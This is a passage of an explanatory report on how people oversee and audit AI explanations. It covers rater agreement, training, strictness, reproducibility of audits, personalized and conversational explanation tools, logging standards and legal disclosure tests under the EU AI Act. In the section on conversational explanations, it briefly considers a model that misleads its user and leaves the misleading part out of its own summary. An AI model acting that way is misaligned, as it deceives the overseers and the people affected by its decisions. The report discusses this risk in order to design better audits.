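The correlations are higher for forecasters than for single forecasts because luck averages out over many forecasts. An event that deserves a 10% forecast still happens one time in ten. The markers were better at comparing forecasters in both datasets, though the tournament difference was not statistically significant. For single forecasts, which are closer to what an overseer approves or rejects, each method did better in one dataset. So the tournament result does not show that a fixed checklist scored by a machine generally beats human readers. The influence of length was more consistent, with a correlation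 of 0.53 in the later dataset.

People don't always prefer longer explanations. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three hired annotators compared methods of replying in explanatory conversations and often rated one method lower because it was wordy. Agreement among all three was low, at 0.167 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although two of them ranked the replies in moderately similar ways.

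### Vague and specific criteria

People often disagree about the overall quality of an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people ranked alternative versions of an explanation. Their agreement on overall quality was between 0.002 and 0.158 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The versions may have been too similar to rank.

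People can agree much more when the criteria are more specific. In *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate and doctoral students in science and education rated 30 illustrated explanations of school problems on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.84 |
| Diagram matches the problem | 0.80 |
| Teaching effectiveness | 0.68 |
| Clear notation and formatting | 0.67 |
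| Text and diagrams work together | 0.64 |
| Layout of diagrams | 0.32 |
| Visual consistency between diagrams | 0.30 |

The same people, looking at the same explanations, were close to unanimous on teaching effectiveness but far apart on whether two diagrams used the same colours, even though teaching effectiveness sounds more like a matter of opinion. Bi and colleagues suspect that they defined the two visual criteria badly.

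Agreement on visual consistency may also have been low partly because the explanations differed little in that respect. When an AI judge scored the full set, average scores for the ten systems that wrote the explanations ranged from 82% to 92% for visual consistency, compared with 37% to 95% for logical coherence. If the human raters saw similarly small differences in visual consistency, they had few clear differences to agree on. Layout scores varied more widely, so this cannot explain the low agreement on layout.

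People can disagree even about whether an explanation is correct. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) reports inter-rater kappas of 0.42 for correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. The wording of a rating question can also affect agreement. One question in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, covers whether an explanation makes the decision easier to understand, whether it is clear and concise, and whether it helps to identify errors or biases. Someone who finds an explanation clear but useless for finding errors has to choose which part to answer, so two people with the same view may give different scores.

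Splitting a general question into several criteria doesn't always help, because people may give the same answer to all of them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants used five criteria to rate explanations of what would have had to be different for an AI system to decide otherwise. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in their scores, so they seem to have rated all five criteria based on one general impression.

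An overall score can still be reliable if its meaning is concrete. For *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024), annotators gave each explanatory conversation one score from 1 to 5 and reached an alpha of 0.61. A 1 meant that the person receiving the explanation showed no understanding, and a 5 meant that they clearly showed understanding. The annotators could look for this in the conversation instead of relying on their own taste.

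How much people agree on which words justify a label also depends on the material. Mihaila reports an agreement score (alpha) of 0.84 for words that make a film review positive or negative, and 0.64 for words that make a sentence ungrammatical. Words such as "excellent" are easy to spot, whereas a grammatical fault can lie in the relation between several words. Both scores come from two people checking highlights that a language model had proposed. Starting from the same suggestions probably made them agree more than if they had picked the words unaided.

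### What training changes

Training appears to raise agreement a lot, although most of the evidence comes from comparisons that also changed other things. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), online crowd workers first rated the quality of explanations, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.139. The researchers then switched to research assistants, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and tested them on five explanations. Anyone who failed got another training session and a second test. The assistants' ratings had an alpha of 0.721.

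These were different people, so some of the improvement may come from recruiting more careful raters. The test also favoured candidates who already agreed with the researchers, and one person failed it twice. High agreement among people who pass such a test shows that an organization can find and train people to apply its standard, but it isn't evidence that the standard is right.

Experts also agreed closely after a shorter training programme in *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a project that generates feedback for students. Three experts attended a one-hour workshop where they discussed each criterion and tried a few examples. They then judged 48 explanations by answering yes-or-no questions about each, and reached a kappa of 0.71. The researchers attribute the agreement to the workshop. The yes-or-no questions may have contributed as much, and because all three experts attended the workshop, the study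 can't show how closely untrained experts would have agreed.

The clearest evidence on whether training reduces disagreement comes from classifying documents rather than judging explanations. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web*, ten annotators classified three batches of 50 documents each. After each batch they discussed their disagreements, and the researchers revised the guidelines. Over the month of training, the annotators' agreement (kappa) rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. The same people annotated every batch, so recruitment can't explain the rise, but the third batch may have been easier.

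Trained people can agree on whether an explanation meets a criterion and still disagree on whether to rely on it. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025), a thesis that includes the iLLuMinaTE project, also reports on educators who reviewed explanations of predictions about students. They found the explanations useful for deciding what to do but disagreed about which to trust.

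### Error, strictness and real differences

Two overseers can disagree for at least three reasons, and kappa does not distinguish among them. One of them may make a random error, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong guess on a borderline case. One may be consistently stricter than the other. Or they may know or value different things.

If two overseers differ only in strictness, the stricter one will reject some explanations that the other approves, but never the reverse. Suppose that in the example of 100 explanations, one overseer had approved 90 and the other had approved 60, all of them among those 90. They would still agree on 70, and the first overseer would have approved all 30 of the others. Both might rank the explanations identically and differ only in where they set the pass mark. In the original example, each overseer approved 75, including some that the other rejected, so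 strictness alone cannot explain their disagreements.

Examiners have long used a statistical method, the many-facet Rasch model, to separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. For a simple choice between approving and rejecting, it comes down to this:

log(odds of approval) = quality of the explanation − strictness of the overseer

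An overseer with strictness 0 has a 73% chance of approving an explanation of quality 1, while one with strictness 2 has a 27% chance. The full model adds terms for how demanding each criterion is and for each step on the rating scale. Researchers can estimate a person's strictness and correct for it, but they need to repeat the estimate because strictness can drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out.

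Strictness also matters for machine overseers. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted statistical models to hate speech ratings by nine language models and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. Standard evaluations would largely have hidden these differences.

To estimate how strict each officer is, a bank needs to give some of the same cases to several officers. Otherwise, an officer who rejects many notices might just be receiving bad ones. If the presentation is personalized, a high rejection rate could also come from the version of the notice that the officer saw. The same problem affects anyone trying to repeat a whole audit.

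To separate random error from real differences between people, you have to show each person the same case twice. Air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiment rejected almost a quarter of their own earlier solutions, so people can disagree with themselves often. If officers reviewing the same notice a month apart agree with their own earlier verdicts no more often than with a colleague's, most of the disagreement between them is probably random error. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, even after correcting for how strict each officer is, they probably know or want different things.

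A shared standard with clear wording and worked examples removes the errors that come from guessing what a criterion means, but people will still have lapses, which only a second reader or averaging several readers' judgments can reduce. Agreeing on a pass mark and training people on borderline cases can remove much of the difference in strictness, until their standards start to drift.

Differences in knowledge are harder to handle, because a shared standard can hide them without resolving them. A loan officer might have learned that one supplier of credit records often reports the same debt twice. She would distrust notices that rely on that supplier's figures, while her colleagues would pass them. If the bank told everyone to check only that the stated reasons match the model's calculation, she would pass these notices too. The officers would agree more often, but the bank would lose its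 only warning about the duplicated debts.

Differences in values can go unnoticed in the same way. More training in reading notices will not settle whether notices should name the factors with the largest calculated shares or the one most worth correcting. The bank can legitimately choose one aim, since applicants should not be treated differently because of an officer's preference. But high agreement among officers who follow the bank's rule does not mean they would have chosen it themselves.

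A low kappa is therefore not always a problem to fix. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* argues that researchers studying how people respond to explanations should keep the variation in people's ratings, because it is part of the response. This is right for research on users, but it applies less to overseers, since a bank can report a range of customer opinions but has to reach one decision when it refuses a loan.

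### Agreement on the wrong feature

People can agree closely because they all rely on the same misleading sign. The tournament data show how averaging can produce this. Each rationale received about 11 ratings, and the average correlation between two raters who shared many rationales was 0.33. If all the raters were like these, a standard formula predicts how closely the averages of two separate panels of 11 would match:

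11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) ≈ 0.84

The two panels' average ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with each other, but only 0.07 with accuracy and 0.62 with length. Averaging removed much of the random error but kept the shared preference for long rationales. An organization that ran both panels might see their agreement and conclude that it had a dependable measure of good reasoning.

A sense of understanding can mislead people in the same way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied how much of the explanations was correct. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI system worked. When only 55% of the content was correct, 37% still agreed, although participants were much worse at predicting what the system would do. A standard that accepted any explanation the overseer claimed to understand would therefore accept many faulty ones.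 Organizations also can't rely on readers to notice false statements. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) had 216 people and 14 language models rate explanations of film recommendations, and found that neither group reliably detected content that wasn't factual.

Shared tools can create agreement too. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts. Those who saw AI-generated explanations agreed with one another more than those who did not, and the gain extended to the least reliable annotators. The explanations may have drawn everyone's attention to real signs of advertising. But a tool that pointed everyone to the same false sign would also raise agreement, so the increase alone does not show that the annotators' judgment improved.

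AI systems that replace people as judges can also disagree. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had seven language models classify 186 claims from research papers using the same written guide. The models' agreement (alpha) was 0.66 on how strong a paper's method was and 0.56 on how strong its claims were, but only 0.11 on how confident they were in their own classifications. The researchers treat the higher figures as a check on consistency, not proof of validity, because models trained on similar texts may share biases.

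Overseers can therefore agree closely and still all miss the same errors. In the refused loan described earlier, two careful officers might check only that a notice named the factors with the largest calculated shares. They could reach a kappa of 1 and still both pass a notice that left out a false credit-use figure.

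## Can an audit be repeated if each overseer saw something different?

A bank can test whether its audits are dependable by having a second auditor repeat one. Suppose a compliance auditor examines 40 loan refusals and reports that six of the notices gave inaccurate reasons. The audit is reproducible if a second auditor, working independently, reports the same six. Both may still have missed the same errors. But if they disagree, the bank can't tell whether the six findings reflect a problem in its system or the first auditor's habits.

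### What a repeat requires

The second auditor needs the same evidence as the first, so the bank has to store the inputs and outputs. It must also store the model version, because an updated model may score the same application differently. She also needs the same acceptance standard and the same procedure, including how to choose cases and how long to spend on each.

If everyone uses the same tool, a second auditor can mostly tell what the first one saw from the tool's version number. A personalized tool needs a fuller record. If the auditor adjusts it herself, the bank must also save her settings. If the tool adapts to her, the version she used in March may no longer exist in June, so the bank has to save either the screens she saw or a frozen copy of the tool that can reproduce them. The record should include any warnings and advice, in the order they appeared.

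Without this record, the bank can't tell whether an auditor overlooked the false credit-use figure on her screen or never saw it because the tool had moved it out of view.

### Testing the person and the version separately

The same problem arises when a bank compares overseers. Suppose overseer A catches 8 of 10 planted faults with A's version of a tool, and overseer B catches 5 of 10 with B's version. A may be better at checking, A's version may be the better tool, or each version may suit its owner. The bank can't tell which until each overseer has also tried the other's version. Each row of this table shows invented results that would fit the two original scores.

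| Explanation | A with A's version | A with B's version | B with A's version | B with B's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better at checking | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A's version is the better tool | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Each does better with their own version | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The benefit of a personal fit is the average score with one's own version minus the average score with the other person's:

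benefit of fit = (A with A's + B with B's) / 2 − (A with B's + B with A's) / 2

This is 0 faults in the first two rows and 3 in the last. The first row would be a reason to train B, and the second would be a reason to give everyone A's version. Only the last supports personalization. Real results would probably mix all three patterns.

Each round of the test needs new faults of similar difficulty, because people remember the ones they have seen. Overseers also need time to practise with the unfamiliar version. Otherwise, they might do better with the familiar one only because they are used to it, not because it suits them. The bank has to freeze an adaptive tool during the test so that it doesn't start adapting to the borrower.

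Ten faults per round are too few for this test, as they are for estimating one officer's miss rate. Suppose each overseer catches 75% of faults with their own version and 65% with the other overseer's. The bank would need about 160 faults for each of the four combinations of overseer and version, or more than 300 per overseer, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

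No bank could plant that many test cases in one officer's work without crowding out the real ones. A bank could instead pool results from many officers, with each trying their own version of the tool and a colleague's. That would show whether personalization helps on average, but not whether it helps officer A.

### How well judgments repeat when everyone sees the same thing

Human judgments can fail to repeat even without personalization. The ReproHum project asked laboratories to repeat published experiments in which people had judged machine-written text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The laboratories followed a common procedure and could not discuss their work with other teams or contact the original researchers. If an instruction was unclear, a coordinator either obtained an answer or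 chose one solution for every laboratory repeating that experiment.

In each row below, every number is the score of one text-writing system, in the same order for both runs.

| What people judged | Raters in each run | Original scores | Scores in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four summaries was the most and least informative | 7 | 0.06, −0.13, −0.18, 0.26 | 0.08, −0.13, −0.19, 0.25 |
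| Readability of questions and answers, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4.71, 4.08, 4.95 | 3.85, 3.14, 4.38 |
| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 90, 70, 87, 85, 86, 85 | 46, 49, 73, 68, 65, 75 |
| Whether a scientific definition contained an error (share that both raters flagged) | 2 | 16%, 33%, 67% | 57%, 51%, 54% |

Repeating the summary experiment gave almost the same results. In the readability experiment, the second group was stricter but ranked the systems in the same order. In the meaning experiment, the system that came first in the original came last in the repeat.

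The last experiment is the closest to oversight, because the raters were looking for errors and could check facts online. Belz and colleagues also give the share of definitions that at least one rater flagged, so the average rate for each pair of raters can be calculated from the two shares. The average rater flagged about 27%, 43% and 77% of the three systems' definitions in the original experiment, and about two thirds of each system's definitions in the repeat. A difference in strictness can't explain this change, because the second pair flagged more of the first system's definitions but fewer of the third's.

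However, the two raters in each pair gave the same verdict on roughly three quarters or more of the definitions. A bank that measured only how often its two auditors agreed could therefore think its audit was reliable, even though another pair would reach a different conclusion about which system makes the most errors.

Belz and colleagues gave the same task to two language models, which ranked the three systems in the original order. The researchers think the original result is probably closer to the truth, but warn that the laboratory may have run the repeat properly with an unusual pair of people.

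Across 26 sets of experiments from 2023 to 2025, results tended to repeat better with more raters and simpler judgments. Belz and colleagues measured how much scores varied between runs, roughly as a percentage of the average score. They treat values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. The value was below 23 in 13 of the 14 sets with at least seven raters. In the other set, more than 130 people in each run counted the facts that a text got wrong, and the value was 85. When groups of the same size counted the facts it got right, the value was 12. This gap may be partly because wrong facts were rarer, which would make small differences in the count large in percentage terms.

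*ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeated an experiment in which three people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts. Across the original and two repeats, the scores for how well the explanations covered the relevant points varied by 28, which is near the poor end of the middle range.

None of these people were professional auditors. The experiments with many raters also often used simple choices, so the results can't show how much each of these two features helped. But they do suggest that two auditors are too few to establish how reliably people find errors. If two auditors use different versions of a tool and disagree, the bank can't assume that personalization caused the disagreement, because two pairs of people using the same instructions can disagree just as badly.

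ReproHum's organizers first tried to copy every detail of the original experiments, then gave this up as infeasible and reasoned that a sound evaluation should hold up despite minor differences. The same argument applies to audits. If two auditors see the evidence in different forms and reach the same finding, their agreement is more convincing than it would be if their screens were identical, because a misleading screen is less likely to have caused it. Disagreement is harder to interpret when the screens differ, though saved copies of what each auditor saw can help.

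### The financial auditor's rule on records

The international standard on audit documentation, which Ireland's regulator publishes as IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), already requires financial auditors to keep records that allow an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand, among other things, the nature, timing and extent of the work. An experienced auditor is someone inside or outside the firm who has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant rules, the client's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The FRC, the British regulator, uses the same wording.

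The rule bases its standard for the record on a role, that of a competent outsider, and leaves the first auditor free to use charts or tables. A bank could do the same with AI oversight, letting auditors use personalized tools as long as each auditor leaves a file that a competent outsider can follow. To test this, the bank could give the file to such an outsider and ask which cases the auditor checked, what the tool displayed, and why each notice passed.

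Two differences limit the comparison with financial audits. First, understanding an audit is easier than repeating it, since a reader may follow every step in the file and still reach a different verdict. Second, an invoice looks much the same to every accountant, whereas an adaptive tool may present the same loan decision differently to each auditor. The file for an AI audit would therefore have to include what the tool displayed as well as the underlying evidence.

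### Explanations through conversation

Conversation with an AI system is the most personal form of explanation and the hardest to repeat. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through dialogue. In the paper's definition, a method counts as agentic interpretability if the model actively assists the user over several turns, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals and produce a fixed output, such as a list of influential training examples.

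Kim and colleagues argue for personalization partly on grounds of efficiency. Without information about its user, a model has to guess what needs explaining or else explain everything at length. A good teacher avoids this by finding out what the student already knows and teaching just beyond it. Kim and colleagues expect even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project to need different explanations, because one may think in pictures and another in text.

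Kim and colleagues also want people to keep up with AI systems that may come to know things no human does. In earlier research, chess grandmasters learned new concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version that would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then choose puzzles to suit. Their examples are hypothetical, and they did not measure whether an AI system explains itself better when it models its user.

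The main attraction for an overseer is being able to ask follow-up questions. A loan officer could ask what would happen to the score if the credit-use figure were wrong, which a fixed notice may not cover. But the model's answer may be wrong even if the model is cooperating fully. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

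They also acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in one that is trying to mislead its user, so they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes uses better, including audits for deception or hidden goals. They note that even without deception, a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

Kim and colleagues still think talking with a deceptive model could be useful. Researchers could question it while altering its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. The model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. The evidence of a lie would still come from the measurements, which a second team could repeat.

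They add that long questioning gives a dishonest model more chances to contradict itself. Two auditors with different conversations might catch contradictions that neither would notice alone. If the model tells one auditor that late payments decided the refusal and the other that they hardly mattered, at least one answer is wrong. But the bank can find such contradictions only if someone keeps and compares both conversations.

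### Whether a summary is enough

Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for others to inspect. A chart of important factors looks about the same to everyone, so people can share it, criticize it and reach a consensus. Kim and colleagues reply that the user can ask the model for a summary report at the end, like meeting notes. People can use the report to check their understanding, and improve the report with the model over several drafts.

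This works well enough for the purpose they describe. A developer who has spent an hour learning how a model handles long documents could give colleagues a useful account of it. An audit needs more, as the refused loan shows. Suppose the officer asks why the system recommended refusal. The model names late payments and recent inquiries, and the officer asks two questions about the payments and seems satisfied. Credit use never comes up. An accurate summary would record that the officer discussed late payments and inquiries and found the reasons clear. An auditor reading it could not discover the false credit-use figure, because the summary covers only what was discussed.

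Redrafting the report might not help, because the officer who missed the figure would also check the drafts. Using the same model to give the explanation and write the summary also creates a conflict of interest, because a model that misled the officer could leave the misleading part out of the summary. Using a separate program to write the summary would reduce this risk, but the summary still wouldn't cover questions that nobody asked.

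A full transcript is better evidence than a summary because it shows an auditor what the officer read and asked and what the model left unanswered, so the auditor can judge whether the officer had good grounds to approve. Repeating the conversation is harder. Kim and colleagues list reproducibility among the main difficulties of their approach, because the user's responses are part of the method and small changes in wording can produce substantially different answers. The bank could replay the officer's exact questions to a saved copy of the model with its randomness fixed, but any new question from the auditor would make it a different conversation.

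A transcript also omits the model's assumptions about the officer. The bank could store these if the model kept them in an explicit profile. But if they are only implicit in the model's internal state, an auditor can see that the model left out credit use, but not whether it did so because it had classified the officer as an expert who didn't need to be told.

Researchers could test the summary reply with planted faults. One group of overseers would question a model about cases that contain known errors. Other auditors would then review each case using the summary, the transcript, or the fixed record of inputs and factor contributions. If auditors with only the summary caught as many faults as those with the record, the reply would hold for audits too. Until someone shows this, an organization should treat the summary as a guide to the evidence and keep the evidence as well.

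### Europe's draft standard for logs

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18229-1, sets logging requirements for organizations that sell AI systems or put them into service. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical groundwork, while the European one connects it to the logging rules in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists auditability among the purposes of the international standard.

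The European draft organizes logging around events that help people analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial change to the system, and events that help the organization using the system monitor it. In its table of contents, only the part on remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places, has a heading for the people involved in review, and no heading covers what a reviewer saw. A company could log each display as an event, but if it logged only the system's inputs and outputs, a second auditor could not reconstruct a personalized screen.

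The draft may still change. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 with a warning that it was not yet a European Standard, and the Danish consultation ran until 20 August, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Rules about reviewers' screens would fit naturally in a companion draft on human oversight, whose public comment period ends on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

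The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, which can include credit assessment, until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards says the European Commission must harmonize the finished standards before companies can use them to demonstrate compliance.

### Outside audits at six US companies

In the United States, six companies have agreed to outside audits before anyone has settled how to conduct them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

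- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements.

In December the White House published dates for these commitments. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

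The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor needs a test of whether a control works, and the published commitments don't require the six auditors to use the same one. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could produce a common test. The commitments also don't require keeping records for a second auditor. If each auditor writes its own procedure and keeps its working papers private, six favourable reports could rest on six different tests that no outsider could repeat.

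## To whom must an explanation be understandable in law?

An auditor needs to know whose understanding counts before judging whether a company explains its AI systems well enough. There are at least three possible tests: whether the explanation meets the usual standard of the profession giving it, whether it gives a reasonable person in the recipient's position what they would need, and whether it gives the actual recipient what they need. Judges have considered all three in medicine, where doctors must explain a treatment's risks before a patient can give informed consent.

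### Three tests for a doctor's explanation

In the early 1970s most American courts used the professional test, judging what a doctor had told a patient by what doctors customarily disclosed. Federal appeal judges in Washington rejected it in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a case about a young man who developed paralysis after a back operation. His surgeon had not told him of that risk, which the surgeon put at about 1%. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom on disclosure, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of staying silent. They also thought patients differed too much for a general practice to determine what a particular patient should be told. Their more fundamental objection was that the test let doctors decide how much patients could know about a choice that belonged to the patients.

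The judges decided that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably give it weight in deciding on the treatment. Doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection. The judges thought it would be best for a patient to hear about every risk that he personally would consider significant, but they rejected that rule as well, because a doctor would have to guess what those risks are.

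The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) combines the second and third tests. A woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured by lack of oxygen. Under the court's test, quoted in *Change in Doctors’ Information Obligations*, doctors must disclose a risk if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if they know, or should know, that it would probably matter to this patient.

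The personal half of this test can add to what a doctor must disclose but doesn't reduce it. But the judges wanted a dialogue that the patient could follow, and held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting a signature. They accepted less predictable lawsuits in order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

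The same three tests could apply to the tool a loan officer uses to check refusals.

| Test | What a doctor must disclose | When the loan officer's tool is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What responsible doctors usually disclose | It shows what banks usually show |
| Reasonable person | What would matter to a reasonable patient in that position | A competent loan officer could use it to judge a refusal |
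| Particular person | What would matter to this patient, as far as the doctor knows or should know | This officer can use it to judge a refusal |

Software could weaken the practical objection to the third test. A doctor may see a patient only a few times, whereas a tool can record how an officer handles thousands of files. But it can learn which errors she tends to miss only from the few files with known errors.

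Oversight also differs from consent because an overseer decides about somebody else, which software cannot change. Lady Hale, one of the judges in Montgomery, wrote that a patient may act on her own values. She may accept risks to give birth naturally, or give up a natural birth to avoid them. The way a loan officer reads may be a good reason to give her a sentence instead of a chart, but her values are not a reason to refuse an applicant whom her colleague would accept. The medical cases therefore support fitting an explanation to the person who receives it, but not giving each overseer a personal acceptance standard.

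### What the AI Act requires for overseers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and for deployers, which use them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the text as EU lawmakers amended it in the summer of 2026. The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so they would cover the bank's system in the refused-loan example.

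Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. The deployer here is a bank, so under this article it would be enough for the bank as an organization to understand the instructions and use the system properly, even if some loan officers do not understand them.

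Article 14 is closer to a test based on the individual. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
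- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Whether an overseer interprets an output correctly depends partly on the overseer, whereas a stop button can be the same for everyone. The provider designs the system before it knows which officers at the bank will oversee it, so in practice it can only design for a type of person, such as a trained loan officer. Although Article 14 could be read as referring to the actual officers, this limit makes the duty look more like the reasonable-person test, with the role defining the person's position.

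The requirement on over-reliance is also limited, because overseers must only be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A warning on the screen might achieve this without helping anyone catch more errors. The provider would still have to meet the article's general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If an officer cannot interpret the standard chart, the bank could train her, give her a different display or assign somebody else. The Act leaves that choice to the bank, so it permits personalized tools but does not require them.

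The summer's amendments weakened a more general duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they only have to support its development, and need not guarantee a particular level for any individual. Article 26 still requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

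A bank that personalizes a tool itself also takes a legal risk. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on all the duties of a provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a bank added software that hid some factors from experienced officers, and they could no longer interpret the output correctly, the change might count as a substantial modification. A provider can reduce this risk by including the alternative displays in its original assessment.

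### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Article 14 bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because those are some of the most likely uses.

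"Separately" could mean only that each person makes their own decision. The article does not specify whether they should see the match in the same form. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in 25. If they always make the same mistakes, for example because the same badly cropped photograph misleads them both, they will still confirm one in five and the second check adds nothing. Different displays might make the two checks more independent.

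### When the duties apply

The EU has postponed the oversight duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26, among other requirements. They start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In Recital 40 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers attribute the delay to technical standards arriving late and national authorities being set up slowly.

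Some systems may be exempt for longer. Under recital 39, a provider that lawfully puts the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A loan-scoring system that a company launches in mid-2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

Once the duties apply, the missing standards will affect which test overseers get in practice. Article 14 does not specify how well an overseer must interpret an output, and technical standards, which industry experts help write, are supposed to help fill such gaps. If those standards describe whatever companies already display, something close to the professional test that the judges rejected in *Canterbury* could return.

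### The right to an explanation of a decision

People affected by a high-risk system have a separate right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. They have this right if a deployer relies on the system's output for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of high-risk use, including credit scoring but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

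It is uncertain when this right starts to apply. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amendments leave unchanged any date they do not specifically address. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that nobody has the right before then, an applicant could answer that the Act already lists credit scoring by name, and a court may have to decide.

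An older right, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she lacked the means to pay. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

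An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

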